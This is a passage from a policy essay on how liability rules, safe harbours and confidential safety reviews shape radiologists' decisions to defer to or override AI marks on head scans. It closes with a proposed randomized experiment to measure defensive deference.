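Counting needless stops also acts on the first premise, by making the downside of caution visible. A clean repeat scan doesn't prove the radiologist was wrong to order it. If she correctly orders repeat scans when the chance of a bleed is 25 per cent, three out of four will be clean. The estimates in the safety file are more useful than the scan results. If radiologists ordered 100 repeat scans after putting the chance of a bleed at 8 per cent on average, many of them were probably stopping below the 20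 per cent threshold. The hospital could then change its rules without imposing the balancing penalty on individual doctors.

The fourth premise, that the overrides do some good, is still in question. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, which often uses data from days or weeks of decisions and can lead to changes in the AI, the task or the organisation. The most demanding form of effective oversight also reduces the risks that human intervention introduces. Comparing each overseer's overrides with the results would help measure those risks.

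Measuring how often an overseer's overrides improve decisions takes many cases. Suppose 60 per cent of a radiologist's overrides improve the decision. The hospital needs about 90 overrides to reduce the margin of error to 10 percentage points, which is just enough to distinguish her from someone whose overrides are right half the time. At two overrides a week, that takes most of a year, and the count may have to restart whenever the manufacturer updates the software. The results are therefore better suited to feedback and training than to discipline.

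### Change who is liable

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people who meet stated conditions. It could protect a radiologist who overrides the AI, provided she examined the marked region and recorded, before anyone knew the outcome, a reason that a competent colleague could accept. This acts directly on the first premise. In the earlier example, removing the extra blame of 5 would return her threshold from 10 to 20 per cent. Doctors in the military hospitals ordered fewer tests for patients who couldn't sue, which suggests that doctors would respond to such a change, although the study didn't involve AI. Injured patients would bear the cost unless somebody else compensated them.

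The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, is campaigning for a different kind of protection. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make one party cover another's legal costs, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

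In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA says a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires a particular product should be responsible for harm caused by the product's errors. This continues older AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, which assigned all applicable liability to whoever mandates the use of AI.

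These proposals mainly address harm caused by the AI's own errors, so they might not protect a radiologist who overrides a correct mark. If they don't, they could increase defensive deference. Suppose the protection halves her loss from needless stops that follow a wrong objection, from 1 to 0.5, while her loss from a harmful override stays at 9. Her threshold for stopping after an objection falls from a 10 per cent chance of a bleed to about 5. If the protection also halves her loss from a bleed that the AI missed, from 4 to 2, she will sign reports that the AI has cleared whenever the chance of a bleed is below 33 per cent. To avoid this, the protection would need to cover reasonable overrides and reasonable agreement equally. An AMA brief on state policy raises the wider issue of liability for both using and not using AI tools.

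Developers would bear much of the cost of the AMA's proposals through insurance premiums and damages, and would probably pass some of it on to hospitals and patients through higher prices. Hospitals would pay for errors in the products they require. Developers would have a stronger reason to make their systems accurate, but they might also make the systems object too often, just as banks facing heavy fines file too many reports.

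Patients could go uncompensated if the law protects the doctor and a contract protects the developer. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful death case in which the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If the law had also protected the doctor, the family might have had nobody to sue.

Sharing liability would reduce this risk, but it helps the overseer only if it covers harmful overrides. If the hospital took half of the extra blame of 5, her threshold would rise from 10 to about 13 per cent. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, disagrees with the AMA about sharing. Law360 reports the AMA's complaint that the federation's principles would make the physician solely liable for harm involving these tools.

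### Careless overrides and missing evidence

These protections may shelter careless people, because fear of blame can restrain a radiologist who is rushing to clear her list, and a safe harbour would remove that restraint. A hospital that wants to protect radiologists who override the AI should therefore first give them enough time to read their scans.

The safe harbour could exclude some carelessness. A radiologist who dismissed a mark after two seconds hasn't examined it, and the software can record how long she had the image open. Aviation draws a similar line between honest errors and gross negligence. Written reasons are weaker evidence of care, because people can copy the same sentence into every file or ask an AI to write it. Random audits would catch some of this. An organisation could also at first apply the safe harbour only to decisions where overseers have useful private information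 and their past overrides have improved results, which would exclude the bail judges.

Confidential safety reviews give people less to fear from speaking frankly, but an injured patient may need the same information to prove a case. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, says that patients may already struggle to learn how an AI product works, to propose a better design, or to prove that it caused their injury. The parties they sue may also blame one another or have shifted liability by contract.

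A reasonable compromise is to keep what people say during the safety review confidential but let the patient obtain the facts. In the sample entry, the patient could obtain the AI's mark, its error rates, the decision and the radiologist's reason, but not the radiologist's numerical estimates or the reviewers' discussion. The patient would lose some damaging evidence, such as an estimate of 30 per cent beside a signed normal report, but without confidentiality the radiologist would probably never have written that number down. The patient would also gain evidence about the software's error rates, which could help in a case against its manufacturer. A jury could still see the AI's mark and hold it against the radiologist, so confidentiality can't replace a safe harbour.

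### An experiment to isolate the effect of recording

The radiologist test proposed earlier would vary only whether the AI's mark stays on file. A larger version could also vary who sees the mark and whether anyone reviews needless stops.

Radiologists would read archived head scans whose true results the researchers already know, so no patient would be at risk. They would all see the same AI marks, some of them wrong, and some files would include an older scan that the AI never had. The researchers would randomly assign each radiologist to one of three recording rules:

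- The mark disappears once she decides.
- The hospital stores the mark, and only a confidential safety team can see it.
- The hospital stores the mark, and her department head can see it.

Half of the radiologists in each group would learn that reviewers check only for missed bleeds, and the rest that reviewers also check for needless repeat scans, making six groups in all. The reviewers' scores would decide who gets a bonus, so that the review has consequences. Reviewers would learn about missed bleeds in every group, including those where the mark had disappeared. Comparing the groups would then separate the fear of having overridden the AI from the ordinary fear of missing a bleed.

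As in the simpler test, each radiologist would give confidential estimates before and after seeing the mark, and the researchers would pay for accurate ones. Giving an estimate might itself change the decision, so the researchers should skip this step for a random share of the scans.

If radiologists defer out of fear, they should order more repeat scans when the department head can see the mark than when the mark disappears. The extra scans should come mainly in cases where their own estimate is a little below the threshold they use when the mark disappears. Reviewing needless scans should shrink this difference. If the record instead makes radiologists more careful, they should spend longer on the marked region and their estimates should become more accurate. Some might also order fewer repeat scans to avoid looking dependent on the AI, as the freelance workers in Almog's study did.

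The study would need about 380 independent decisions per group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in repeat scans from 50 per cent of uncertain cases in one group to 60 per cent in another. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the actual number would be higher. If each radiologist read 40 uncertain scans and her decisions had a correlation of 0.1, each group would need about 48 radiologists, or nearly 290 across all the groups.

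A hospital could then test part of the design on real patients. Deleting objections might be unlawful, so it could keep them all. It could randomly vary, by department, whether managers can open the override log and whether they also receive a monthly count of clean repeat scans.
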